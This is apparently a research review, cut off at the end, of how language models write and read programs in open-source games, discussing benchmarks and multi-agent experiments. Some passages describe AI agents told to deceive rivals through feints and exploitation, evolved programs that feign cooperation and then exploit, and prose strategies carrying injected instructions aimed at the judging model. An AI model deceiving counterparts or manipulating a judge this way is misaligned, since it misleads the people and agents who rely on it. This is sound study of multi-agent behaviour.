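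Kimi-K2's score of 86.7% is hard to judge because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report what share of the correct answers are "yes". Kimi-K2 would make two-thirds fewer errors than a model that always answered "yes" if that share were 60%, but only one-third fewer if it were 80%. The missing figure also complicates the most striking result in the table, Mistral Small's 40.2%, which is worse than a coin toss. Mistral Small may have given one answer far too often, in which case some of its rise to 79.7% came from correcting that bias rather than from understanding the code better.

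Pooled across models, accuracy was significantly lower on strategies that involve chance, but part of the gap may come from how the programs were labeled. A program that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, of getting through 10 rounds without defecting. If the label comes from a single match, as the paper's description suggests, even a reader who understood that program perfectly would predict its label wrongly about 40% of the time.

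A more serious limitation is that the opponent in the question always cooperates. CooperateBot and tit for tat are both labeled "yes", although an author trying to maximize points would exploit the first and cooperate with the second, and DefectBot is labeled "no" along with a program that defects only in the tenth round. The test does not cover how a program plays against a defector or a copy of itself. It also includes no code written to mislead the model reading it.

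An author with a Python interpreter could also answer SPARC's question by running the program, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did to produce the labels. Reading the program is more useful for finding behaviour that a few test matches would miss, such as defecting only when its opponent's code contains a particular word. A model could do well on SPARC and still be poor at finding such behaviour.

### Small edits that change what a program does

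Some evidence on this harder kind of reading comes from outside game theory. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, tested whether models can tell if two programs always produce the same output. No procedure can answer this for every pair of programs, but their benchmark, CETBench, uses Python solutions to programming-contest problems, which are short enough for people to check.

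Oza and colleagues made between one and five small edits to each pair. Each of the seven types of edit had a harmless form and a form that changes the program's behaviour. For example, the harmless form of one edit reverses an "if" condition and swaps the two branches, so the program still does the same thing. The harmful form reverses only the condition. In a Prisoner's Dilemma program, that would turn "if the rival cooperated, cooperate; otherwise defect" into its opposite. Oza and colleagues ran the contest's test cases to confirm that each edit had the intended effect.

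The table shows how often five of the models were right.

| Model | Two identical programs, no edits | Identical programs after a harmful edit | Equivalent programs written differently, no edits | Equivalent programs written differently, harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 99.0% | 30.5% | 78.7% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 81.0% | 73.0% | 71.8% |
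| GPT-5-nano | 100.0% | 90.5% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100.0% | 93.0% | 57.1% | 54.8% |

Mistral 7B almost never detected that an edit had changed what a program did. Its answers seem to have depended on how similar the programs looked. The newer models detected most of these edits, but GPT-5.1 also classified nearly half of the equivalent pairs as different, whether or not they had been edited.

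In an open-source game, a player that overlooks a harmful edit may cooperate with an exploiter, while one that wrongly rejects an equivalent program loses a willing partner. The second error is a milder form of CliqueBot's problem, which is that it rejects copies of itself with extra spaces or changed comments. GPT-5.1 overlooked fewer harmful edits than GPT-4o but wrongly rejected more equivalent programs. When Oza and colleagues gave equivalent and non-equivalent pairs equal weight, GPT-5.1's overall accuracy was almost the same with the edits (83.9%) as without them (84.7%). The word "brittle" in the paper's title describes the small models much better than it describes GPT-5.1.

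Step-by-step reasoning helped every model that tried it on SPARC, but it made GPT-4o worse at spotting harmful edits. With it, GPT-4o caught 65.5% of the edits in otherwise identical programs, down from 81.0% without it, and 47.6% in differently written ones, down from 77.4%. For many of the differently written pairs, models correctly answered that the programs were not equivalent, but cited the harmless difference in algorithm and missed the error. A model that reasons this way would also reject a program that used a different algorithm but had no error.

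These results are compatible with the higher scores on SPARC, because two programs are equivalent only if they agree on every input, whereas SPARC covers 10 moves against one known opponent. Training also helps. After Oza and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs, it caught 77.0% of the harmful edits to identical programs. The models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

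### From the author's understanding to the program's

SPARC and CETBench measure the skill of the language model that writes a program, not the skill of the program it submits. The submitted program can analyze its rival's code only with string searches and syntax trees, so Kimi-K2's 87% score is little evidence of how well its programs can tell a cooperator from a defector.

A model can write what it has understood about a rival into its program as a prediction of the rival's moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner give an example from the ninth meta-round of a Coin Game run. The model, playing blue, concluded that the red player's last program was greedy and fully predictable, and that in most situations it went for the red coin unless the blue one was at least two steps closer. The model's new program contains a copy of this rule and uses it to simulate the rival's reply to each move it could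 make. It then picks the move that leaves it furthest ahead.

The new program does not read the rival's current code, so its predictions rely on the assumption that the rival will not change. Even if the rival stays the same, the predictions may be wrong, because the program appears to pass the two coins to the copied rule in the wrong order. The simulated rival would then go for the blue coin when the real one would go for the red. If so, the program mispredicts the rival even though the model that wrote it understood how the rival behaves.

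The alternative is to write a general check that works on code the author has not seen, but this is hard with simple tools. Counting the letters "C" and "D" cannot distinguish a conditional cooperator from a program that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects, because both must be able to return either move. A syntax tree shows where each move is returned, but the program still has to work out when the rival would reach that line. A more elaborate check also makes a program longer and more tangled, and so harder for a rival's check to analyse. In the main experiment, the programs read their rivals' code most in the first meta-round and much less after that.

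Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested general checks more directly in a smaller experiment, where DeepSeek-V3 wrote what they call similarity-based cooperators. In each of 10 runs, two agents wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played one 20-round match. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

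The totals probably reflect eight matches of unbroken cooperation and two in which cooperation failed almost from the start. Ten matches of 20 rounds contain 400 moves, so 85.5% is 342 cooperative moves. In a match of unbroken cooperation, 38 moves follow mutual cooperation, 19 by each player, so eight such matches would account for 304 of the 306 cases. Other combinations are possible, because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not give results for each match. Whatever the combination, cooperation hardly ever broke down once both programs had begun it, even in the last round.

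This is a good result for programmers who could not agree on a text beforehand, as they would have to with CliqueBots. But much of the cooperation came from the prompt, which included advice to consider cooperating at first and to fall back on something like tit for tat if the analysis of the rival's code was inconclusive. Two programs that ignored each other's code and played plain tit for tat would have cooperated on every move, so reading code was not needed for the cooperation in this experiment and may even have caused some of the defections.

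The checks suggested in the prompt were crude enough to cause mistakes. One was to count how often "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE" appear in the rival's code. Another was to treat very short programs as simple and perhaps cooperate with them, but to be cautious about long and complex ones. This second check could lead a program to cooperate with DefectBot, which is very short. It could also make two careful cooperators suspicious of each other, because a program that carefully analyses its rival is long. An exploiter could pass the first check by adding "COOPERATE" to its code a few dozen times, a weakness that entrants in the human tournaments had already run into.

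Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner matched these programs only with each other. Their experiment therefore shows that the programs can cooperate with others of the same kind, but not that they can recognise a defector from its code. Testing that would require pairing them with exploiters and comparing them with programs that receive the same instructions but have no access to the rival's code.

### Strategies written in prose

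Another design avoids the problem by keeping a language model in the game. In the Open Strategy Dictator Game, an online tournament, players submit a few lines of prose instead of a program. One player, the "dictator", divides 60 units between the two. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both strategies and decides how much the dictator's strategy gives this recipient. The recipient makes no move, so a dictator who wants to reward cooperators has to judge how the recipient would act as dictator.

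An example tournament had six strategies. Two are unconditional: "friend-to-all" always splits evenly and "tiger" always takes everything. The other four depend on the recipient:

- "Conditional-cooperator" splits with strategies that share with other conditional cooperators and not with those that wouldn't reciprocate.
- "Hard-line" refuses both selfish strategies and those that are generous to selfish ones.
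- "Anti-exploiter" splits with anyone who seems kind, cooperative or generous, provided they share with more than copies of themselves.
- "Intelligence" splits with any strategy whose choices depend on the recipient's strategy in a non-trivial way.

The table shows how many of the 60 units each dictator gave away. The last two rows mostly follow from the strategies' fixed rules.

| Dictator | To each of the four conditional strategies | To friend-to-all | To tiger |
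|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional-cooperator | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard-line | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Intelligence | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-exploiter | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Friend-to-all | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tiger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four conditional strategies split evenly in all 16 pairings among themselves, from *Round 1* to *Round 34*, although they define a good partner differently and share too little wording for a string search to have matched them. The model also distinguished conditional from unconditional cooperators, a distinction SPARC does not test. Most of the conditional strategies behaved like PrudentBot. Conditional-cooperator gave friend-to-all nothing in *Round 18*, as did hard-line in *Round 6*, but anti-exploiter split with it in *Round 33*.

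In plain units, this did not make them more successful than tiger. Across both roles in all 36 pairings, conditional-cooperator, hard-line, intelligence and tiger each received 390 units, anti-exploiter received 360 and friend-to-all received 240. Payments always total 60 per pairing, so sharing does not increase the total. Players have a reason to share because the game scores them on the logarithm of what they receive. On that scale, two payments of 30 are worth more than one of 60 and one of nothing, and tiger falls well behind.

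The model's judgments lack the guarantee that a proof gives FairBot. In *Round 30*, the model judged that intelligence counts as a conditional cooperator, partly on the assumption that players who ignore the recipient's strategy would probably defect anyway. That assumption is false of friend-to-all, which ignores the recipient's strategy and always shares. Intelligence gave friend-to-all nothing in *Round 31*. Conditional-cooperator is instructed to give recipients the benefit of the doubt, so the even split was defensible, but the reasoning behind it was partly wrong.

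Intelligence also has a loophole that none of the six strategies exploited. A strategy that took everything from cooperators and shared only with selfish players would depend on the recipient in a non-trivial way, so Intelligence would have to give it 30 and would get nothing back.

A strategy written in prose can also contain text meant to influence the model that reads it, such as a claim that the strategy is fair or an inserted instruction. The prompt partly guards against this by presenting the recipient's strategy as numbered lines of data and telling the model to follow only the dictator's strategy. However, all six example strategies contain honest descriptions of what they do, and none changed during the tournament, so the results don't show how well the model would cope with authors who study its judgments and rewrite their text to get past them.

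## What the programs turn into over repeated rewriting

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's main experiment, each agent rewrites its program nine times, each time after studying its rival's last program. The Prisoner's Dilemma programs became simpler with rewriting, and the Coin Game programs became more complicated. In both games, the programs read their rivals' code much less after the first meta-round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner explain the Prisoner's Dilemma results by saying that the agents discovered that variants of tit for tat are nearly optimal and hard to exploit. But two tit for tat programs are not in equilibrium when the agents know that the match lasts 10 rounds, and the agents may have had other reasons to cooperate.

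### Payoffs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner show the payoffs in bar charts and describe their order in words, but don't give exact values. All three types of agent earned the most against cooperative (CPM) agents. Payoff-maximising (PM) agents did best in the Coin Game, while the ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the pairing. PM agents and deceptive (DPM) agents both exploited CPM agents, but only moderately. DPM agents did not substantially outperform their rivals in either game.

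The small gains from exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma are what one would expect if the CPM agents submitted tit for tat. A rival that defects while tit for tat cooperates goes 5 points ahead. Tit for tat then defects until the rival cooperates, and regains the 5 points in that round, so it never finishes more than 5 points behind. DefectBot beats it by 14 to 9, and a program that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects beats it by 32 to 27. The second result is moderate exploitation, since the exploiter still earns most of its points from cooperation. However, a 10-run average could look the same if most matches were fully cooperative and a few went badly wrong, and the charts do not distinguish these cases.

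Deception also had few opportunities to work. A misleading program can fool the rival's program while they play, but only if the rival's program reads code, which the programs did less and less. It can also fool the language model that writes the rival's next program, but this is difficult because the model sees how the deceptive program played as well as its code.

### What the agents were trying to do

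Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used another language model, GPT-4o, as a judge to describe the strategies. For each program from the second meta-round onwards, the judge received the agent's prose plan and code, along with the rival's plan and code from the previous meta-round, and decided which of five features the program had. As with the payoffs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner chart the rates for each type of agent and describe them in words, but they give an exact figure only for independent development.

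| Feature | What the judge looked for | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Counter measure | Defends against the rival's last program or neutralises it | The most common feature of CPM agents; also common among PM agents |
| Exploitation attempt | Takes advantage of a perceived weakness in the rival's last program | Most common among DPM agents, common among PM agents and rare among CPM agents |
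| Direct imitation | Copies core logic from the rival's last program | Occasional, mainly among CPM agents |
| Feint | Seems designed mainly to mislead the rival | Frequent only among DPM agents |
| Independent development | Shows no clear reaction to the rival's last program | 9.9% of responses across all types |

The pattern was similar in both games. In their presentation slides, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner summarise it as "strategic mechanisms steerable by objectives".

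The objectives clearly affected the plans, but it's less clear how much they affected the programs' behaviour. The prompt for the plan states the objective twice, and the judge reads the plan, including any deception that a DPM agent describes in it. The judge could therefore label a program a feint because the agent planned one, even if the code wouldn't mislead anyone. An exploitation attempt also counts even if it earns no points. The labels are best understood as a record of what the agents tried to do, and the payoffs suggest that many of the DPM agents' attempts gained little.

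The 9.9% figure has a similar problem. Each game produced 1,080 programs after the first meta-round, so if the figure covers both games, the judge classified about 214 of 2,160 programs as independent of the rival's last one. But the prompt instructs the agent to begin its plan by analysing the rival's last code. An agent could discuss that code and then submit the same tit for tat program as before, and the judge might still classify it as a reaction. Researchers could check this by giving the judge a previous program from a different run and counting how often it still reports a connection.

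GPT-4o also makes mistakes when reading code, as its CETBench results showed, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report a comparison with human judges.

### Complexity and code reading

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also measured the code directly, which avoids relying on the plans. They used two standard complexity measures and their own Opponent Script Access Score.

The first measure, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through a program. For a simple function, it equals one plus the number of branching points. The following program plays tit for tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth:

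```python
def strategy_function(my_history, opp_history, my_program_code, opponent_program_code):
    if len(my_history) == 9:
        return "D"
    if not opp_history:
        return "C"
    return opp_history[-1]
```

The program has two "if" statements, so its complexity is 3. Deleting the first one leaves ordinary tit for tat, with a complexity of 2. CooperateBot and DefectBot have no branches, so their complexity is 1.

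The second measure, Halstead Effort, estimates how hard a program is to understand from the symbols it contains. Let n₁ be the number of distinct operators, such as "+" or "==", and n₂ the number of distinct operands, such as variables and constants. N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of times that operators and operands appear. The usual formula is

Effort = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂).

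A program with 4 distinct operators used 10 times and 6 distinct operands used 15 times has an effort of about 415. If the program doubles in length without using any new symbols, its effort rises to about 1,661. The measure therefore increases quickly with repetition, even when the strategy is no more sophisticated.

The software that computes the Opponent Script Access Score uses a program's syntax tree to trace where information from the rival's code goes. For example, if a program counts how often "D" appears in the rival's code and stores the result in a variable, the software marks that variable and any condition that uses it. It would mark nothing in the body of the tit for tat variant above. Because the analysis examines a program's text without running it, it can also register code that reads the rival's program but doesn't affect any move.

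In the Coin Game, both complexity measures rose steadily until the last meta-round, when they fell slightly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both fell throughout. The access score was highest in the first meta-round of both games and then dropped sharply.

Some of the simplification in the Prisoner's Dilemma probably comes from the drop in code reading, since a program that stops parsing its rival's code loses many branches and symbols. In the Coin Game, the programs grew even though they too read less code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner attribute the growth to the difficulty of reasoning about positions, new coins and the rival's movements. They call the slight fall at the end an "end effect", but the Coin Game prompt gives the number of the current meta-round but not the total. Agents had no obvious way to know that the tenth meta-round was the last, so the fall may be noise.

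The fall in complexity in the Prisoner's Dilemma is consistent with convergence on tit for tat, but it would also occur if the agents converged on CooperateBot or DefectBot, which are even simpler. The complexity measures would be almost useless for detecting programs that defect near the end. Adding a last-round defection to tit for tat raises cyclomatic complexity by only 1, and moving the first defection from round 10 to round 9 changes one number in the code and leaves the complexity the same.

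The programs may have stopped reading their rivals' code because, after the first meta-round, an agent can read the rival's last program itself and write its response directly into the new code. In the first meta-round, the agent has no earlier program to study, so run-time reading is the only way to learn anything about the rival. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner favour this explanation, though others are possible. The prompt for the Prisoner's Dilemma asks in every meta-round how the program will use the rival's current code, so a change in the instructions did not cause the drop.

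Whatever the reason, the drop affects how to interpret the cooperation, because programs that ignore the rival's current code cannot deter deviation the way two CliqueBots do. Run-time reading probably did not support most of the cooperation in later meta-rounds, although the average could hide a minority of pairs that kept reading each other's code.

### Whether tit for tat would last

Tit for tat is nearly optimal against itself. It earns 30 points, about 94% of the 32 that the program shown above would earn against it. But a gain of 2 points is still a reason to switch, and the same gain is available at every step of the unravelling described earlier.

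When two programs both play tit for tat until round k and defect from then on, they cooperate for k − 1 rounds and defect for the remaining 11 − k, so each earns 3(k − 1) + (11 − k) = 2k + 8. The best response to such a program is to start defecting one round earlier. This earns 2k + 10, always 2 points more than matching the rival, and leaves the rival with 2k + 5.

| Rival first defects in | Payoff from matching the rival | Payoff from defecting one round earlier | Rival's payoff in that case |
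|---|---|---|---|
| Never (tit for tat) | 30 | 32 | 27 |
| Round 10 | 28 | 30 | 25 |
| Round 9 | 26 | 28 | 23 |
| Round 5 | 18 | 20 | 15 |
| Round 2 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Round 1 (DefectBot) | 10 | – | – |

If both agents started with tit for tat and always wrote a best response to the rival's last program, their payoffs would fall from 30 each in the first meta-round to 12 in the tenth, for an average of 21. One more rewrite would lead to mutual defection, with payoffs of 10 each.

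Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the outcomes of their experiments as approximate program equilibria. Two tit for tat programs form such an equilibrium, because neither author can gain more than 2 points by switching programs. But so does every later pair as cooperation declines, including two programs that cooperate only in the opening round. An approximate equilibrium in this sense could therefore be almost fully cooperative or almost entirely uncooperative.

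Agents that care about their total over all ten meta-rounds have a reason not to start this process. An agent that defects in the last round gains 2 points once. If both agents then defect in the last round of every later match, each loses 2 points per meta-round compared with full cooperation. The first defection therefore gains nothing overall if one meta-round remains, and loses points if more remain. But in the tenth meta-round, the agents know nobody can retaliate. Patient agents should therefore earn 30 points for most of the run and become less cooperative towards the end. Short-sighted agents should lose about 2 points per meta-round from the start.

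Counting how often the programs defect in rounds 8, 9 and 10 of each meta-round would be the most direct way to distinguish these possibilities. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report these counts, and their payoff charts give only one average for each pairing, so it is unknown whether the programs they describe as variants of tit for tat defect at the end. In their smaller experiment with DeepSeek-V3, cooperation almost always continued to the last round. But those agents never rewrote their programs, and unravelling depends on agents seeing that a rival cooperates to the end and then rewriting their programs to take advantage of it.

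### How reading code could prevent unravelling

The simplest program that could prevent unravelling by reading code is a CliqueBot for the repeated game. It cooperates in all 10 rounds if the rival's code is identical to its own and defects in all 10 otherwise. An author who adds a last-round defection changes the text and can earn at most 10 points instead of 30. A version of DupocBot could search for a proof that the rival will cooperate in every round, and no such proof exists for a program that defects in the tenth.

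Two authors are unlikely to write identical code, which is normally a problem for CliqueBot, but repeated rewriting offers a way around it. If one agent submits CliqueBot and keeps it, the other can copy it in the next meta-round. The copy has to be exact, though, and in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's design the model that writes the program is given only the prose plan, so the agent would have to include the rival's full code in that plan. The judge found some imitation among CPM agents. However, two CliqueBots would have to read each other's code in every match, so the fall in the access score suggests that such pairs were rare at most.

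Kimi-K2's programs would more likely use an imperfect check, such as a search for conditions on the length of the match. Suppose a program defects throughout if its check flags the rival's code and otherwise plays tit for tat. The rival's author can choose ordinary tit for tat or a version that defects in the last round. If the check does not flag the code, the ordinary version earns 30 and the other earns 32. If it does, either version earns 9, because the rival earns nothing by cooperating in the first round and then both programs defect for nine rounds.

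If the check flags the planned defection with probability d and ordinary tit for tat with probability f, the rival expects 32 − 23d from defecting and 30 − 21f from ordinary tit for tat. The check deters the defection if 23d is greater than 2 + 21f. With no false alarms, catching 9% of planned defections is enough, but with a false alarm rate of 20%, the check has to catch about 27%. A check that flags both programs equally often doesn't deter the defection, no matter how often that is.

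False alarms also hurt the program's own author. If the program defects throughout against tit for tat, its author gets 14 points instead of 30. If the rival defects only in the last round, the author still gets 27. Against ordinary tit for tat, a check with a false alarm rate above about 19% therefore loses the author more points on average than a last-round defection would. The check may be even less worthwhile if the rival has shown no sign of planning to defect. This could be another reason why the agents gave up run-time reading.

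Duclaux and colleagues found in simulations that giving programs more information about each other increased cooperation. Those programs came from a fixed library, so the simulations don't show whether language models would write good enough checks or keep them when revising their programs.

### Other explanations for the cooperation

Models also write cooperative programs when they have no access to anyone's code. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs, and the programs could respond only to past moves. When ChatGPT-4o was given cooperative or neutral instructions, its programs cooperated with each other in 99% to 100% of rounds. Under those instructions, both models usually wrote programs that cooperated first and then broadly followed tit for tat. A single defection in the last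 round would change the cooperation rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so these figures don't show whether the programs cooperated at the end of the match. Given these results, it is unsurprising that Kimi-K2's agents ended up with reciprocal programs.

Willis and colleagues suggest that the tendency to cooperate may come from training that aligns models with human values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the game was presented as scientists deciding whether to share findings with a colleague, but it complied when Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering. A model that has read a great deal about tit for tat in training may also recommend it because it is familiar, without working out whether it suits a match of known length. Disguising the game did not prevent this, because the models still recognised its structure and applied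 strategies from game theory.

Programs can also become more cooperative when a model rewrites them without any information about a rival. In one of Willis and colleagues' conditions, the model criticised its own strategy and rewrote it once. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models. The table shows average points per round when two programs with the same instructions met, where 1 is mutual defection and 3 is mutual cooperation.

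| Model | Aggressive programs, original | Aggressive programs, rewritten | Cooperative programs, original | Cooperative programs, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.81 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.56 | 1.87 | 2.99 | 2.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 2.43 | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.23 | 1.49 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.99 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 2.69 |
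| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.02 | 1.07 | 3.00 | 2.85 |

All six models' aggressive programs earned more after the rewrite. Willis and colleagues attribute ChatGPT-4o's improvement to more cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs changed the most, going from complete mutual defection to earning most of what full cooperation would give them. Three models' cooperative programs earned somewhat less, so self-criticism does not always make programs more cooperative. Still, if Kimi-K2's PM and DPM agents became more reciprocal over the meta-rounds, part of that change might have happened even if they had never seen a rival's program.

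Instructions are another possible cause. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), used a 10-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's, but the models chose each move instead of writing programs. Ye and colleagues gave both players the same strategic persona and changed only how the prompt presented it. Two GPT-5.2 players cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version and 23.0% with a more descriptive one. The largest change from reformatting the persona was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

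These effects also depended on the opponent. For GPT-5.2, switching from the plain to the descriptive persona changed cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed strategies, but by 75.2 points when both players were language models. Two agents that react to each other can turn a small initial difference into a large one. Ye and colleagues found the same amplification in two other models, but a slight reduction in DeepSeek-V3.2.

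Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested only one wording of each objective. The CPM, PM and DPM prompts differ in length and detail as well as in what they ask for, so some of the differences between the types might disappear if the prompts were paraphrased. Programs may be less sensitive to wording than moves chosen one at a time, but Ye and colleagues did not test programs.

The overall level of cooperation could depend on the setting described in the prompt. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language model agents tend to cooperate, instead of reaching a Nash equilibrium, when the prompt covers several rounds and the game is not zero-sum. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's Prisoner's Dilemma prompt has both features, but it also asks for a "winning strategy", which may make the agents cooperate less.

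In the Coin Game, the agents had no well-known strategy to copy. PM agents did best there and the programs kept growing, which fits the idea that a familiar answer helped the agents settle on a strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the Coin Game is also harder to navigate, which could also explain the difference. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that strategies in the training data may have influenced the programs.

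The experiment therefore does not separate cooperation based on code from cooperation with other causes. Some fairly simple changes would help:

| Change to the experiment | What a fall in cooperation would suggest |
|---|---|
| Give the programs an empty text in place of the rival's current code | Run-time reading was supporting cooperation |
| Show the agents past moves and scores, but not the rival's old code | Between-round reading was supporting it |
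| Pair each agent with a new rival in every meta-round | Agents were cooperating to avoid later retaliation |
| Play one round per match instead of 10 | Programs were relying on reciprocity within the match |
| Reword the objectives or use another model | The original instructions or Kimi-K2's training mattered |

One-round matches against a new rival each time would be the strictest test of cooperation based on code, because they rule out retaliation during a match and by a program's author between matches.

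### How far the results generalise

The main experiment has only 10 independent runs for each pairing. Each run contains 10 meta-rounds, which are not independent because each program is written in response to the ones before it. An early accident, such as two programs misreading each other and defecting, could affect the rest of the run.

All the agents also used the same model, Kimi-K2. Zúñiga Bolívar's results suggest that the choice of model matters more for exploitation than for cooperation. Programs that the four newer models wrote under neutral instructions cooperated with each other in 88% to 100% of rounds. Aggressive programs did so in anywhere from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). A model better than Kimi-K2 at writing exploitative programs might make deception more profitable than Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found.

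Later studies have changed the design instead of repeating it. Lin and colleagues studied players with shared interests. They had the idea of using language models to interpret rivals' code at about the same time as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, whom they credit with publishing it first. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced programs with prose strategies, arguing that once a language model does the interpreting, the program around the strategy serves little purpose. The paper analyses a larger version of the tournament described earlier, with nine strategies and Claude Opus 4.6 making the decisions. Conditional cooperators again did better than strategies that always share or always take.

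Glass also discusses the drift from conditional to unconditional cooperation seen in Hutter's naive learners, which could also affect agents that keep simplifying their programs. One of Glass's strategies counters this drift by refusing to share with anyone who shares with exploiters, which penalizes unconditional sharing even when no exploiters are present. But none of Glass's strategies changed during the tournament, so it did not test whether authors who revise their strategies would keep such a rule.

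The closest parallel to repeated rewriting is *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, in which five language models repeatedly improved Python programs by studying tournament results. The programs competed against a changing "Hall of Fame" of strategies. Some became cooperators that outperformed standard reciprocal strategies. Others became elaborate deceivers that disguised their intentions, drew the rival into cooperating and then exploited it. Both outcomes appeared across models, whereas Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe simple reciprocal programs. The results differ possibly because the tournament programs had to succeed against a pool of strategies, while Kimi-K2's agents faced the same rival throughout a run.

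## Robust programs and programs tuned to one opponent

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's main experiment, each agent wrote ten programs for the same rival. A program that does well under those conditions may follow a principle that works widely, such as reciprocity, or it may depend on habits that only this rival has. Playing the finished program against opponents its author never saw can help distinguish the two. Several studies of code-writing models have done this, but most used zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Results from those games are evidence about how brittle the programs are, but not about whether they would become cooperators.

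### Writing for a fixed partner

Programmatic Iterated Best Response, an algorithm by Lin and colleagues, is the plainest case of writing code for one known player. It has two nested loops. In the outer loop, two agents take turns writing programs. One agent's program stays fixed while the other agent's language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads it and writes a reply. The inner loop improves the reply over several attempts. The algorithm runs each attempt in a sandbox and returns any crash or failed test to the model with the error message. It also runs several episodes of the reply against the fixed program and gives the model the full record of states, moves and payoffs. A technique called textual gradients turns this feedback into written changes to the model's prompt. The finished reply then becomes the fixed program, and the other agent writes a new program in response.

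Lin and colleagues tried this on three coordination games in which each player chooses one of three actions and both receive the same payoff. The Climbing Game punishes mismatches heavily:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The programs reached the best outcome, 11 each, almost immediately, and they were just as quick in the other two games. Best responses alone don't explain this. If the first fixed program plays C, the best response is C, for a payoff of 5. The partner's best response to that is B, for 6, and the best response to B is B, for 7. Neither player can then gain by changing alone, so the process stops at 7. It reaches 11 only if the program being responded to already plays A. Either the initial programs played A, or o4-mini chose A from the payoff table instead of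 only responding to its partner's code.

The fourth game, a cooperative version of Level-Based Foraging, was harder. Two agents move around a grid and can collect food only if both load it at the same moment, and they score more for finishing sooner. A few episodes came close to the best score Lin and colleagues observed, about 0.554, but the average score varied widely from one rewrite to the next and dropped in the later steps. Some rewrites produced code that would not run.

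These results are weak evidence about conditional cooperation because the players share every payoff and the finished programs do not read each other's code. The algorithm also returns the pair of programs with the highest joint payoff from any step, rather than the final pair. In the foraging game, that pair came from the sixteenth step. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this rule could return two cooperating programs from an early step even if every later rewrite had led to defection.

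A program can be fitted too closely to its partner even when both players have the same interests. In the Penalty Game, another of the three, both players get 10 if one plays A and the other plays C, but they lose points if both play A or both play C. One run could settle on A for the first player and C for the second, and another run on the reverse. Either way, both players would get 10. But if the first player from one run met the second player from the other, they would choose the same action and lose points. Lin and colleagues report no matches between programs from different runs.

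### Writing for a mixture of earlier programs

Code-Space Response Oracles, the method of Hennes and colleagues, replaces the single fixed rival with a growing pool. It adapts an older technique, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which trains each new neural network against a mixture of its predecessors. The "oracle" is whatever supplies the best response, here a language model that writes code. Each iteration has five steps:

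1. Every program in the pool plays every other, which gives a table of average payoffs.
2. The algorithm treats the choice of a program from the pool as a game of its own and computes an equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities, one for each program, such that no program in the pool makes a profit on average against the mixture.
3. The language model receives the rules, together with the code of the programs in the mixture or a prose description of them, and writes a program to beat the mixture.
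4. The new program plays against the mixture, and in some variants the model revises it in light of the score.
5. The program joins the pool.

A single throw of Rock-Paper-Scissors illustrates the purpose of the mixture. Suppose the pool starts with one program, which always plays rock. The best response always plays paper. Once that program joins the pool, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, so the next program always plays scissors. An author who answered only the latest rival would now return to rock and repeat the cycle forever. But with all three programs in the pool, the equilibrium chooses each a third of the time, and nothing beats that mixture on average. Scissors, the newest program, still loses to rock when played alone, so an author who may submit only one program would need one that randomises among the three.

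Yoram Bachrach and colleagues presented a forerunner, LLM-PSRO, in 2025. As Hennes and colleagues describe it, the model received the opponents' full source code and wrote several candidate programs, without feedback for revising them, and the method kept the best. Bachrach and colleagues also compared the programs only with one another. A program can do well in such a comparison by exploiting weaknesses the other programs share, so its results are poor evidence of how it would do against outside opponents. Hennes and colleagues added the revision step, the prose summaries and a set of outside opponents.

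### Average and worst-case results

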